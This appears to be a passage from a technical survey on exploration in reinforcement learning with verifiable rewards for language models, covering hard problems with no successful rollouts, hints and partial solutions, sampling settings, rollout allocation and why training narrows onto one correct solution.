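One response is to train on hard problems alone. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), this steadily raised pass@128 on problems that the base model couldn't solve, whereas ordinary GRPO on the full dataset lowered pass@128 overall. But the model gradually forgot easier problems as it learned the hard ones.

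### When every attempt fails

If no strategy available to the policy ever solves a problem, $p$ is zero however the policy divides its rollouts among them, and more variety only produces more kinds of failure.

A tiny success rate is almost as bad as a zero one. *QuestA* (2025) proves that if every correct solution has a probability below some threshold $\delta$, a run that draws on the order of $1/\delta$ samples has a constant chance of never updating the model. For example, if a single problem has success rate $p$, the chance that $1/p$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^{1/p}$, which is about 37% when $p$ is small.

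*ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a 3-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text read the time correctly from a picture of a clock on 0.03% of prompts. With 32 prompts per step and groups of 8, that rate gives about one correct rollout every 13 steps. Accuracy stayed at zero under RLVR. Yet when the same model was given the reference to revise its failed answers, it corrected 57% of them.

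*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested whether better algorithms could get past this barrier. The model receives a scrambled list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, which has several branches running out from a centre. It must write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. On the hard version, with ten branches of length ten, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced a correct path.

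They tried Dr. GRPO and three methods that add something to the basic recipe:

- **Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning** rewards the model for getting at least one of $N$ answers right, which should encourage varied attempts.
- **VinePPO** scores each reasoning step by sampling continuations before and after it and comparing how often they succeed.
- **Progress rewards** do much the same, but a separate model, the prover, writes the continuations.

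All four methods scored zero on the hard task, even though the two that score individual steps had about five times as much training time as the others to allow for their slower updates. All four learned a small version of the task with three branches of length three, where the model started with about 20% accuracy.

The diversity method's weights on incorrect answers grow very large when failure is nearly certain, and the resulting updates made the model repeat the same characters over and over. A strong KL penalty, relaxed during training, prevented this breakdown, but accuracy stayed at zero. The method also failed on a medium version of the task, with five branches of length five, which plain Dr. GRPO could solve. The incentive for variety therefore hurt performance there, at least in this implementation. Prakash and Buvanesh wrote their own code for several of the methods because no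 official version was available, so some of the failure may come from their code rather than the methods themselves.

VinePPO fails when no continuation succeeds, because every step then has the same value and no step gets credit. Progress rewards can avoid this by using a better prover. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers that solved the hard task about 65% and 85% of the time. Both gave nonzero scores to at least half of the steps, but the model's answers still often became degenerate. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model being trained.

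The model apparently couldn't trace a branch reliably, a skill that every strategy for this task needs. Picking one of the ten branches at random and copying it correctly would succeed one time in ten, but the model never succeeded, so its main problem can't have been a poor choice of branch. Trying a wider range of branches wouldn't have taught it to trace one.

### Easier problems can supply the missing skill

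Changing the data did work. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed equal numbers of medium and hard graphs and trained with unmodified Dr. GRPO, the model learned the hard task. Training on medium graphs alone raised accuracy on hard graphs to about 65%, and they used this method to make the weaker of their two provers.

The easier problems helped only if they required the right skill. Graphs with two branches of length five taught the model to check two branches and then answer, which fails when there are ten. Graphs with five branches of length two could be solved by looking up a single connection, so the model never learned to backtrack. In both cases it mastered the easy half of the data and made no progress on the hard half. Choosing the right difficulty in advance is hard for most tasks, but it wasn't necessary for this one, because a mixture of all four kinds of graph also worked.

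Experiments on mathematics gave nearly the opposite result. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve in 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. They trained the model on 256 of these hard problems, either alone or with 256 easier ones that it solved about 30% of the time. Adding the easier problems sped up progress on the hard set at first, but pass@32 soon levelled off below the level reached by training on the hard problems alone. When the added problems were even easier, with a success rate of about 60%, the model solved still fewer of the hard ones.

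A smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem helps to reconcile the two results. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while a closely related easy problem, equally difficult for the base model, slowed it much less. The medium and hard versions of the graph task require exactly the same procedure and differ only in size, whereas two competition problems may have little in common beyond being mathematics. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a study centred on programming tasks, likewise found that adding loosely related families of problems didn't reliably help with hard ones.

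Training on hard problems alone also worked better in mathematics than on graphs. It achieved nothing on the hard graphs, so adding easier ones could hardly hurt. On the hard mathematics problems it eventually made some progress, which adding easier problems could interfere with.

### More random tokens did not solve more hard problems

Qu and colleagues also tested two obvious ways of making rollouts more varied. In ordinary training on the hard set, the model eventually solved about 6% of the problems. When they added a token entropy bonus and a KL penalty, entropy rose sharply early in training and did not come back down, but the share of problems with no success in eight rollouts stayed close to that of the ordinary run. Loosening the upper clipping limit, so that rare successful rollouts could have more influence, also raised entropy without making more problems solvable.

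Training with pass@k as the reward gave worse results at larger values of $k$, on both pass@k and single-answer accuracy. One reason is that pass@k on a problem can rise only if the single-answer success rate on that problem rises, so the pass@k reward provides no signal where that rate is zero. Another is that it gives some credit to incorrect rollouts, which reduces the contrast between them and the rare correct one.

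These results are strong evidence that random token choices do not enable a model to solve very hard problems. They are weaker evidence about variety in strategy, which none of the three methods targets directly.

A "hard" problem here may still be solvable. A problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 28% chance of producing no correct answer in 128 attempts. Some of the problems in the hard set were probably of this kind, which would explain why ordinary training eventually solved a few. Continued training can work on such problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports cases in which accuracy stayed flat for hundreds or thousands of steps and then rose suddenly.

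### Starting from part of a solution

POPE, short for privileged on-policy exploration, gets its first successes by showing the model the beginning of a known solution. The method works as follows:

1. Take a hard problem and a complete solution, usually written by a person.
2. Cut the solution at several evenly spaced points and let the base model try to finish it from each one.
3. Keep the shortest opening that leads to at least one correct answer. If none does, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
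4. Train on equal numbers of hard problems with and without their openings, using ordinary reinforcement learning.

The model trains only on the continuations it samples, not on reproducing the opening. Qu and colleagues prefer this to fine-tuning on the human solutions, because fine-tuning long enough to fit them made the model memorise them and left little variety for the reinforcement learning that followed. When they stopped fine-tuning earlier, the model wrote reliably in neither its own style nor that of the solutions.

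With these openings in the training mix, the share of hard problems solved within eight attempts without help was about 13% higher than with any of the mixtures of easy and hard problems. On the AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 competitions, POPE reached up to 58% pass@1 and 83% pass@16, against 48% and 77% for the base model. Any reinforcement learning would produce part of that improvement, so the comparison on the hard training problems is better evidence that the openings help.

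Qu and colleagues argue that practice with an opening still helps once the opening is removed, because the model learns to finish the problem from a promising intermediate point and then only has to reach a similar point by itself. Reasoning models often restate and re-derive what came before, so their guided rollouts pass through many states that an unguided rollout could also reach.

They tested this by telling the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing any of the opening. Performance with the opening improved, but pass@32 without it fell. This fits the explanation well, and it means that higher scores during guided practice may not transfer to the original problems.

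*QuestA* gives a theoretical result for a simplified setting: if a hint raises the probability of a correct solution to at least $\delta'$, on the order of $1/\delta'$ samples are enough to learn a policy that succeeds 99% of the time. Raising that probability from one in a million to one in a hundred would therefore cut the required sampling by a factor of roughly ten thousand.

### Hints that the model writes itself

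Complete written solutions aren't always available. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng et al., 2025) introduces NuRL, a method that needs only the final answer to each question. Before training, the model is given each question with its correct answer and generates an explanation of why the answer is correct. It then condenses the explanation into a short hint that contains the key idea but not the answer or the detailed steps.

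During training, the model first attempts every problem without help. Only if the whole group of rollouts fails does it produce a new group, in which all rollouts but one can see the hint. Withholding the hint from one rollout makes it less likely that the whole group succeeds, which would leave no training signal again. The model gets no hints at test time.

Averaged over six benchmarks, the gains over ordinary GRPO were modest:

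| Model | GRPO | With its own hints | With hints from OpenAI's o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.87% | 37.49% | 39.31% |
| OctoThinker-3B-Hybrid-Zero | 42.63% | 44.38% | 45.67% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 79.31% | 80.10% | 80.68% |

NuRL raised pass@1024, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, while GRPO left it about where it was in the base model. Whether RLVR can extend what a model can solve is disputed, but here the hints evidently helped the model solve problems that plain sampling had missed.

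Performance got worse as the hints revealed more, and giving the correct answer outright did harm. A model that can see the answer can earn the reward without finding a way to derive it, so it may learn little that helps it solve the problem unaided. For the same reason, POPE uses the shortest opening that works.

### Choosing between variety, easier problems and hints

The choice depends mainly on how often the current policy solves each problem, so it makes sense to measure that before changing the training method. Sampling 128 answers per problem is a reasonable start. If all 128 fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence), so the problem may need more attempts rather than a different training method.

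If the policy solves a problem occasionally, larger groups and more varied strategies are the right tools. Variety is most likely to help when the failed rollouts keep repeating one approach and leave out other known ones. A quick check is to prompt the base model to use a different method and see whether $p$ rises. If only the wording changes, or token entropy rises while the success rate stays flat, the extra variety probably does not help.

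If many different approaches all fail at the same step, the model more likely lacks a skill. Easier versions of the same task are then worth adding, preferably at several levels of difficulty, as in the graph experiment. Adding easy problems that only share the same subject is riskier. The success rate on the hard problems needs its own curve during training, because the average over the mixture can rise while that rate stays flat.

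Hints suit the remaining cases, in which the model has no successes to build on and there are no closely related easier problems. POPE needs a written solution and NuRL needs only the answer, but both require a model that can use the hint. Repeating the 128-sample test with the hint in the prompt shows whether it can. For code, *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests another option, a warm-up phase with denser rewards, such as credit for each test that a program passes. Once any of these methods produces regular successes on the original problem, training with ordinary sampling can reinforce them, and preserving several strategies becomes useful again.

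## Setting up sampling so that rollouts differ

Once a model can solve a problem occasionally, the training settings determine how much its rollouts differ. A setting can change their wording, their strategies, or both. Most experiments measure only accuracy or entropy, so researchers can easily choose a setting that leaves the model repeating one method in different words.

### How much fine-tuning to do first

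Many developers fine-tune a base model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, so that it learns the answer format and some useful methods. Too many passes over the same solutions can make the model almost certain of every next token, which leaves sampling little to vary. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 2 or 32 passes (epochs) over mathematics solutions, then ran the same GRPO training from both checkpoints:

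| | 2 epochs | 32 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500 pass@1 | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| Further gain on MATH-500 from several attempts | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Average benchmark score before reinforcement learning | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Average benchmark score after reinforcement learning | 17.0% | 14.9% |

The second checkpoint looked slightly better at the start but finished two points lower. Liu and colleagues chose 32 epochs as an extreme case, and averaging the overtrained weights with the base model's undid most of the damage, raising the final score to 17.0%. High entropy alone isn't enough to identify a good starting checkpoint either. An even earlier checkpoint had an entropy of 0.281 but solved only 9.7% of MATH-500 and gained less from extra attempts than the two-epoch checkpoint.

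Other experiments disagree about how much fine-tuning is too much. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trained agents to navigate screens, a model with one epoch of fine-tuning started reinforcement learning with lower rewards than models with up to five, but reached the highest reward. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model that had nearly memorised its fine-tuning data learned as well as one stopped earlier, and only stopping very early did harm. No fixed number of epochs is safe, so it makes sense to save several checkpoints. Pass@1 is a poor way to choose among them, since *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that checkpoints that are stronger before reinforcement learning can finish well behind weaker ones. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) investigates pass@k at a large $k$ instead, because reinforcement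 learning mostly turns success over many attempts into success on the first.

Fine-tuning on solutions from another source can also widen a model's options. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, using 640 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. The fine-tuned model had higher pass@k and a larger number of plausible next tokens at each position, but its answers were less diverse. A third model, trained further with reinforcement learning, had no better pass@k and much less diverse answers.

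The variety of the solutions used for fine-tuning also matters. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) used fixed rules to label the steps in each solution, such as splitting into cases or checking a result, and summarised the steps' order and frequency as a vector. From one pool, they selected a set of varied solutions and an equally large set of similar ones, fine-tuned OLMo3-7B on each, and ran the same reinforcement learning on both models. On puzzle types missing from the fine-tuning data, pass@8 was 16.9 points higher with the varied set.

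That comparison exaggerates the method's advantage because the similar set was deliberately narrow. Against random selection and four other selection methods, the relative gains in average score ranged from 1.2% to 10.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on varied solutions produces more groups of rollouts with both right and wrong answers. On 64 mathematics prompts with eight rollouts each, they found such groups on 54.7% of prompts after fine-tuning on varied solutions and 46.9% after fine-tuning on similar ones. The difference is only five prompts, which is weak evidence for their explanation. The labels can also reflect differences in wording, though they capture strategy better than a plain text comparison does.

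### Temperature and top-p

A higher temperature changes every token, whether or not the model is making a real choice. Suppose that at one position the model picks between algebra, with probability 0.8, and geometry, with probability 0.2. At a routine position, the right token has probability 0.999 and a thousand unsuitable tokens have one in a million each. Going from temperature 1 to 1.2 raises each probability to the power 1/1.2 and rescales the results:

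| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of choosing geometry | 20% | 24% |
| Chance of an unsuitable token at a routine position | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Chance of passing 200 routine positions without one | 82% | 14% |

The choice of strategy hardly changes, but slips become ten times as common. The last row is pessimistic because models can recover from some slips, but the same effect explains why sampling at a high temperature produces broken answers. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) give a bound for this effect in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*. If the chance of leaving a line of reasoning is at least $p$ at every step, the chance of still following it after $t$ steps is at most $(1-p)^t$.

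*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 when training an 8-billion-parameter model on code. The lower temperatures kept entropy steadier but gave worse results, while high temperatures risked an uncontrolled rise in entropy.

Top-p removes the slips in the example. With a threshold of 0.95, it keeps only the right token at the routine position and both options at the choice of strategy. But if algebra had 96% and geometry 4%, top-p would remove geometry, and sampling more rollouts would not bring it back.

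A method meant to encourage exploration can still make rollouts less varied. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) measured variety in text and in equations separately on 500 mathematics problems. Two variants of GRPO with exploration-oriented objectives produced less variety of both kinds than plain GRPO, at every number of samples.

### When sampling and training probabilities differ

The policy gradient assumes that rollouts come from the same probabilities that the training code differentiates. This fails if the sampler uses top-p, or a temperature other than 1, and the training code ignores it. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, worked out what follows. Let $\pi$ be the policy's next-token probabilities and $\mu$ the sampler's. Adding a constant $c$ to every advantage changes the raw token scores $u$ by an average of

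$$\Delta u = \alpha\, c\,(\mu - \pi)$$

This is zero if the two distributions match, so subtracting a baseline normally does no harm. In the earlier top-p example, where three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the third is cut, $\mu - \pi$ is about (+0.07, +0.03, −0.10). A positive $c$ sharpens the policy. A negative $c$ raises entropy by giving probability to the token that the sampler leaves out, which doesn't make the rollouts more varied unless that token becomes likely enough to pass the cut. Sampling at a temperature above 1 without truncation reverses both effects.

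GRPO's advantages sum to zero over the rollouts in a group, but the average advantage per token can be nonzero, because many implementations weight all tokens equally and so give long rollouts more weight. For example, if a correct rollout has 100 tokens with an advantage of +0.5 and an incorrect one has 300 tokens with an advantage of −0.5, the average per token is −0.25. Wrong answers are often longer, which makes the average negative, so entropy tends to drift upwards under top-p sampling.

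Small choices, such as how to treat answers that hit the length limit, can reverse the drift in entropy. Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model in runs that differed only in this treatment. Entropy rose when these answers counted as failures and fell when the update left them out, but the runs were indistinguishable with exact sampling.

The simplest fix is to sample at temperature 1 without truncation. Otherwise, the training code should divide its raw scores by the sampling temperature and rescale the probabilities over the tokens that the sampler allowed. Reweighting each token by $\pi/\mu$, a common correction, doesn't work for truncation because the ratio is the same for every allowed token (0.9 in the example). It shrinks the drift only slightly, and in the experiments 98% of the drift remained.

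A 9-billion-parameter model's held-out accuracy after ten steps was 8.8 points higher with rescaling over the allowed tokens than with the mismatch left uncorrected. Rescaling made no difference under exact sampling.

### More rollouts or more prompts

For a fixed number of rollouts, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Here is what 1,024 rollouts produce on problems that the policy solves 2% of the time:

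| Prompts × rollouts | Chance that a group contains a success | Expected groups with a signal | Expected correct rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 × 16 | 28% | 17.7 | 20.5 |
| 16 × 64 | 73% | 11.6 | 20.5 |
| 2 × 512 | over 99.9% | 2.0 | 20.5 |

For a fixed total number of rollouts, larger groups concentrate correct answers on fewer problems without increasing their total number. This helps if suitable problems are scarce or if the aim is to see several strategies for the same problem. A strategy that appears in 1% of rollouts is absent from most groups of 16, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512.

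Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, tested groups of 512 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with groups of 16. They continued training with each group size on the same hardware:

| Rollouts per prompt | Prompts per step | Extra hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
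| 16 | 512 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 128 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 | 128 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The large groups did better in less time, partly because the hardware generated rollouts about twice as fast in large batches. But the gain in pass@1 was small, a third of a percentage point over more than 10,000 problem instances, with about 140 hours of training for each method.

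Along with changing the group size, the team used eight times as many rollouts per update and raised the learning rate to match. They tested no group sizes between 16 and 512, so the results can't show where returns begin to diminish.

The share of samples in groups with a signal also rose, from 41% to 62%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to more diverse samples, but larger groups are more likely to contain both right and wrong answers even if the policy's outputs are no more varied.

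Another option is to give some prompts more rollouts than others. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example with 4 rollouts for an easier question and 12 for a harder one, instead of 8 each. If the policy solves them 50% and 5% of the time, the chance of a signal falls from 99% to 88% on the easier question and rises from 34% to 46% on the harder one. The expected number of groups with a signal stays at about 1.33, so this helps only if the harder question is worth more to learn from.

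*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts into difficulty bins and automatically adjusts the number of rollouts per prompt in each bin, while keeping the overall average fixed, for example at four. Schemes that allocate rollouts by difficulty need up-to-date difficulty estimates, and they don't make the sampling itself more varied.

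### Discarding groups without a signal

After the verifier scores the rollouts, DAPO's dynamic sampling discards uninformative groups, keeping only those with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout. It continues sampling prompts until the batch is full, so every group in the batch contributes to the update. In the BroRL comparison, 41% of samples passed this filter with groups of 16. At that rate, filling a batch takes about 2.4 times as many rollouts as the update uses. DAPO also includes clip-higher, a looser limit on probability increases, to slow entropy loss.

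The filter removes hard problems far more often than moderate ones, and it removes every problem that the policy never solves. Suppose the policy solves half the problems 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. With 16 rollouts per problem, nearly all the moderate problems pass the filter but only 15% of the hard ones do, so hard problems make up 13% of the batch.

Discarding all-wrong and all-correct groups loses no reward signal, but it can do harm indirectly, because the extra updates on moderate problems that replace them can interfere with progress on hard ones. Discarded prompts should go back into the pool, since the policy may solve them later. Logging all-wrong and all-correct groups separately also helps, because a rising discard rate can mean either that the policy has mastered the data or that it is stuck.

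*ExTra* (2026) uses groups that DAPO's filter would discard because their rollouts all fail or all succeed. When every rollout fails, it restarts generation from promising partial solutions, selected by entropy. Restarting this way can narrow the search to a few openings, so on easy prompts, where every rollout succeeds, the method also rewards novelty among the correct answers.

### Branching at uncertain tokens

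Ordinary sampling generates each rollout from the beginning. A tree-structured sampler instead generates text until the next token is uncertain, continues from several candidate tokens, and repeats this along each branch. LATR, one such method, also removes branches that remain too similar by edit distance. Because edit distance compares text, LATR can keep two branches that word the same calculation differently. Branches also share all the text before the fork, so if that text already commits to a strategy, they can differ only in the details.

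Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, compared LATR with other samplers, including their own method, REFT. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO and groups of 8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Sampling method | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.53% | 95.38% | 98.64% |
| LATR | 84.61% | 96.06% | 97.73% |
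| Temperature 1.2 at the most uncertain 40% of tokens | 85.67% | 95.68% | 97.95% |
| Temperature 2 at the first token only | 85.59% | 95.83% | 98.56% |
| REFT | 86.28% | 96.13% | 99.39% |

LATR raised pass@8 and lowered pass@64. Both differences are small, and the benchmark is nearly solved at 64 attempts, so this is weak evidence against branching in general. The slowdown was clearer, with LATR and the two existing multi-temperature methods in the study taking 1.34 to 4.81 times as long as ordinary sampling to generate rollouts.

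### Varying the first token

REFT changes only the first meaningful token of the response, usually a word such as "First" or "Let", which comes after any marker that opens the model's reasoning. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the most likely opening token an average probability of 0.653 and the twentieth most likely about one in 77,000. When Kim and No forced each opening in turn, accuracy was 87.7% with the most likely and 85.4% with the twentieth. Raising the temperature would still rarely produce the twentieth opening. Even at temperature 2, it would appear in only 1.4% of groups of 8 responses.

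The procedure has three steps:

1. List the policy's 20 most likely first tokens for the prompt.
2. Choose four of them at random, with equal probability.
3. Give each an equal share of the group, for example two rollouts each in a group of 8, and generate the rest normally.

*Where Rollouts Begin*, the version Kim and No presented at ICML 2026, tested the method on four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The later version covers eight models, up to 14 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method raised average pass@1 over four mathematics benchmarks from 37.6% with GRPO to 43.8%, and average pass@64 from 69.0% to 71.5%. Three of the four benchmarks have only 30 or 40 questions, but the pass@1 gain held at 3 to 5 points over three training seeds on each of three models.

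REFT deliberately samples the first token from different probabilities than the policy's. Kim and No don't correct for this mismatch because doing so would undo the extra coverage. To check that the gain didn't come from distorted updates to the first token, they removed that token from the loss. REFT still beat GRPO with the same change, by 85.75% to 84.61% at pass@1 on GSM8K. Moving the procedure to the second token, or to the most uncertain of the first 64, gave smaller gains. The section on spotting a loss of diversity explains why early steps have so much influence.

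It is less certain whether the different openings lead to different strategies. The rollouts still varied more in meaning with the first token removed, but Kim and No measured this with embeddings, which can differ when only the phrasing has changed. The method may also work less well for base models. The accuracy of the base version of Google's Gemma4-31B fell from 70.0% with the most likely opening to 55.3% with the twentieth most likely, while the instruction-tuned version stayed at about 96.6%.

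### Guidance from a weaker model

A weaker model can also supply the opening of a solution. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had small models write solutions to the training problems and kept only the first part of each. They cut each solution just before the larger model's entropy dropped most sharply from one step to the next, because they took this drop as a sign that the larger model had adjusted to the unfamiliar text. During GRPO training with groups of 8, a fifth of prompts included such an opening, and the larger model wrote the rest.

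The averages over six mathematics benchmarks, for Qwen2.5-7B, were:

| | pass@1 | pass@128 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 27.83% | 72.15% |
| GRPO | 38.29% | 67.76% |
| GRPO with openings from Gemma-2-2B | 39.01% | 70.71% |
| GRPO with openings from LLaMA-3.2-1B | 38.15% | 69.06% |
| GRPO with openings from Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38.88% | 67.22% |
| GRPO with the model's own openings | 38.12% | 68.79% |

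Gemma's openings recovered about two thirds of the pass@128 that GRPO had lost, but the untrained model still scored higher. Random cutting points worked almost as well, with a pass@128 of 70.19%. Using openings on half the prompts lowered pass@128 to 67.89%, and using them on every prompt gave 68.54%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are sensitive to such settings.

The openings were rarely good advice. A DeepSeek model graded 200 from each source and judged most of those from Gemma and LLaMA to be misleading or empty of guidance. The Qwen models wrote better openings, but these helped less. Shen and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from moving the model away from what it usually writes. The model may be learning new strategies or only practicing how to recover from odd text, and neither pass@k nor entropy can distinguish the two.

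In S2L-PO, Xu and colleagues have a smaller model from the same family write complete rollouts early in training, and the larger model gradually takes over until it generates all of them. Using a 1.7-billion-parameter model to help train an 8-billion-parameter one this way, they report an 8.8% gain on AIME 2024. This seems to contradict the poor results with Qwen openings. The difference may be that the smaller model determines every step of a complete solution, whereas after a short opening the larger model can return to its usual patterns.

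They chose small models because a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model overtakes the 8-billion-parameter one in pass@k at 32 or more attempts. They read this as a sign of more varied strategies, but pass@k alone can't establish that. Mesh Learning (covered in the section on training objectives) targets strategy more directly by putting it in the prompt. A direct test for any of these samplers is to draw rollouts from the same checkpoint with and without the change, take equal numbers of correct rollouts from each set for each problem, and have a judge model count the distinct strategies.

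## Why reinforcement learning favours one correct solution over others

Varied sampling can put several correct methods into the same group, and the verifier gives them all the same reward. Ordinary training still tends to let one method displace the rest. Since the rewards are equal, the cause must lie in how training uses them. The effect appears even in the simplest case, where a policy picks one complete answer from a short list.

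### Three answers to one problem

Suppose the policy keeps a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each answer $i$. It turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$ with a softmax, the formula that a language model uses for tokens, at temperature 1. Answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, so the average reward is $J = \sum_k p_k r_k$. Raising $z_i$ makes answer $i$ more likely and every other answer less likely. In symbols, $\partial p_k / \partial z_i = p_k(\mathbf{1}[k=i] - p_i)$, where the bracket $\mathbf{1}[k=i]$ is 1 if $k = i$ and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the average reward is therefore

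$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \sum_k r_k\, p_k(\mathbf{1}[k=i] - p_i) = p_i r_i - p_i J = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

The expected change in each logit is proportional to $p_i(r_i - J)$. The advantage, $r_i - J$, is the same for every correct answer, but $p_i$ differs between them. The factor $p_i$ appears because the policy draws answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, and each draw of a correct answer reinforces it.

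Take two correct answers with probabilities 0.30 and 0.10, and a wrong one with 0.60. The average reward is 0.4:

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Expected logit change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common, correct | 0.30 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.18 |
| Rare, correct | 0.10 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.06 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.24 |

The common correct answer receives an update three times as large as the rare one because it is sampled three times as often. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the probabilities are about 0.38 for the common correct answer, 0.11 for the rare one and 0.50 for incorrect answers. Both correct answers have become more likely, but the ratio between them has risen from 3 to 3.4.

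With very small steps, it's possible to work out the whole path. For the two correct answers, $dz_1/dz_2 = p_1/p_2 = e^{z_1 - z_2}$, so the quantity $e^{-z_2} - e^{-z_1}$ never changes. The three logit changes also add up to zero. Together, these two facts fix the probabilities at every level of accuracy:

| Accuracy $J$ | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Ratio | PCMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
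| 40% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.38 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.12 | 3.9 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.04 | 24 | 0.08 |
| 99.9% | 0.986 | 0.013 | 74 | 0.03 |

The rare correct answer's probability rises at first, while both correct answers take probability from the wrong one. It peaks at about 0.125, when accuracy is near 70%, and then declines, even though the rare answer's reward is never lower than the common one's. Late in training, the ratio of the common answer's probability to the rare one's roughly triples each time the error rate falls tenfold.

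GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies all three expected changes by the same number, so the policy follows the same path at a different speed.

Maximising $J$ doesn't require this narrowing. If each step added the same amount to both correct logits, accuracy would still climb towards 100% and the ratio of their probabilities would stay at 3. Both correct answers earn the same reward, but the update rule weights each answer by how often it appears, which favours the more common one.

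### The general theorem and its assumptions

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version. For any two outcomes $i$ and $j$ with advantages $a_i$ and $a_j$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

If both outcomes are correct and rewards are 0 or 1, the right-hand side becomes $(1-J)(p_i - p_j)$, which is positive whenever $i$ is the more common of the two. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

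- The reward comes at the end and depends only on the outcome.
- The policy has a separate logit for each outcome.
- Training follows the exact expected gradient in infinitely small steps.
- The objective is expected reward and nothing else.

The third assumption removes sampling noise, so the result shows that a small initial lead for one solution is enough to cause narrowing, even without bad luck or poor exploration.

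Sinha and colleagues go further and call collapse inevitable, with the leading answer pulling ahead of the others exponentially. Growth is exponential while the advantages stay roughly constant, but with 0/1 rewards the factor $1-J$ shrinks as the policy improves, which slows the growth. In the three-answer example, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy takes several times as long as all the training before it, so a real run could easily end with the rare answer still at a few percent. Sinha and colleagues also state that the equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties, provided that the objective remains expected reward. But adding either term changes the objective and has its own effect on the policy, so the theorem doesn't establish that regularised training must collapse.

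Their experiments do show collapse with an entropy bonus. In one, an agent moves across a grid to one of two goals with equal rewards, with 35 paths to goal A and 7 to goal B. GRPO found both goals early in training, but by the end nearly all of its samples went to A. Each path to A contributed to the update, so A received more of it in total. In another grid, with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on just one. The regions lie at different distances from the agent's starting corner, so ease of access may have helped determine which one GRPO favoured here too. Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's probability to cancel the factor $p_i$ (the section on changing the objective covers it).

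A language model has a logit for each next token, not for each complete answer. The derivation still applies to a single token choice if $r_i$ stands for the success rate of rollouts that continue with token $i$, but the rewards may no longer be equal. If starting with algebra leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and starting with geometry does so 80% of the time, the higher reward favours algebra on that problem, in addition to any reinforcement algebra gets for being common.

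### When nearly every rollout is correct

At $J = 1$, every expected logit change is zero. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that any policy that gives only correct answers reaches the maximum reward, whether it always gives one answer or divides its probability evenly among a hundred. The objective does not move the policy from one of these to another.

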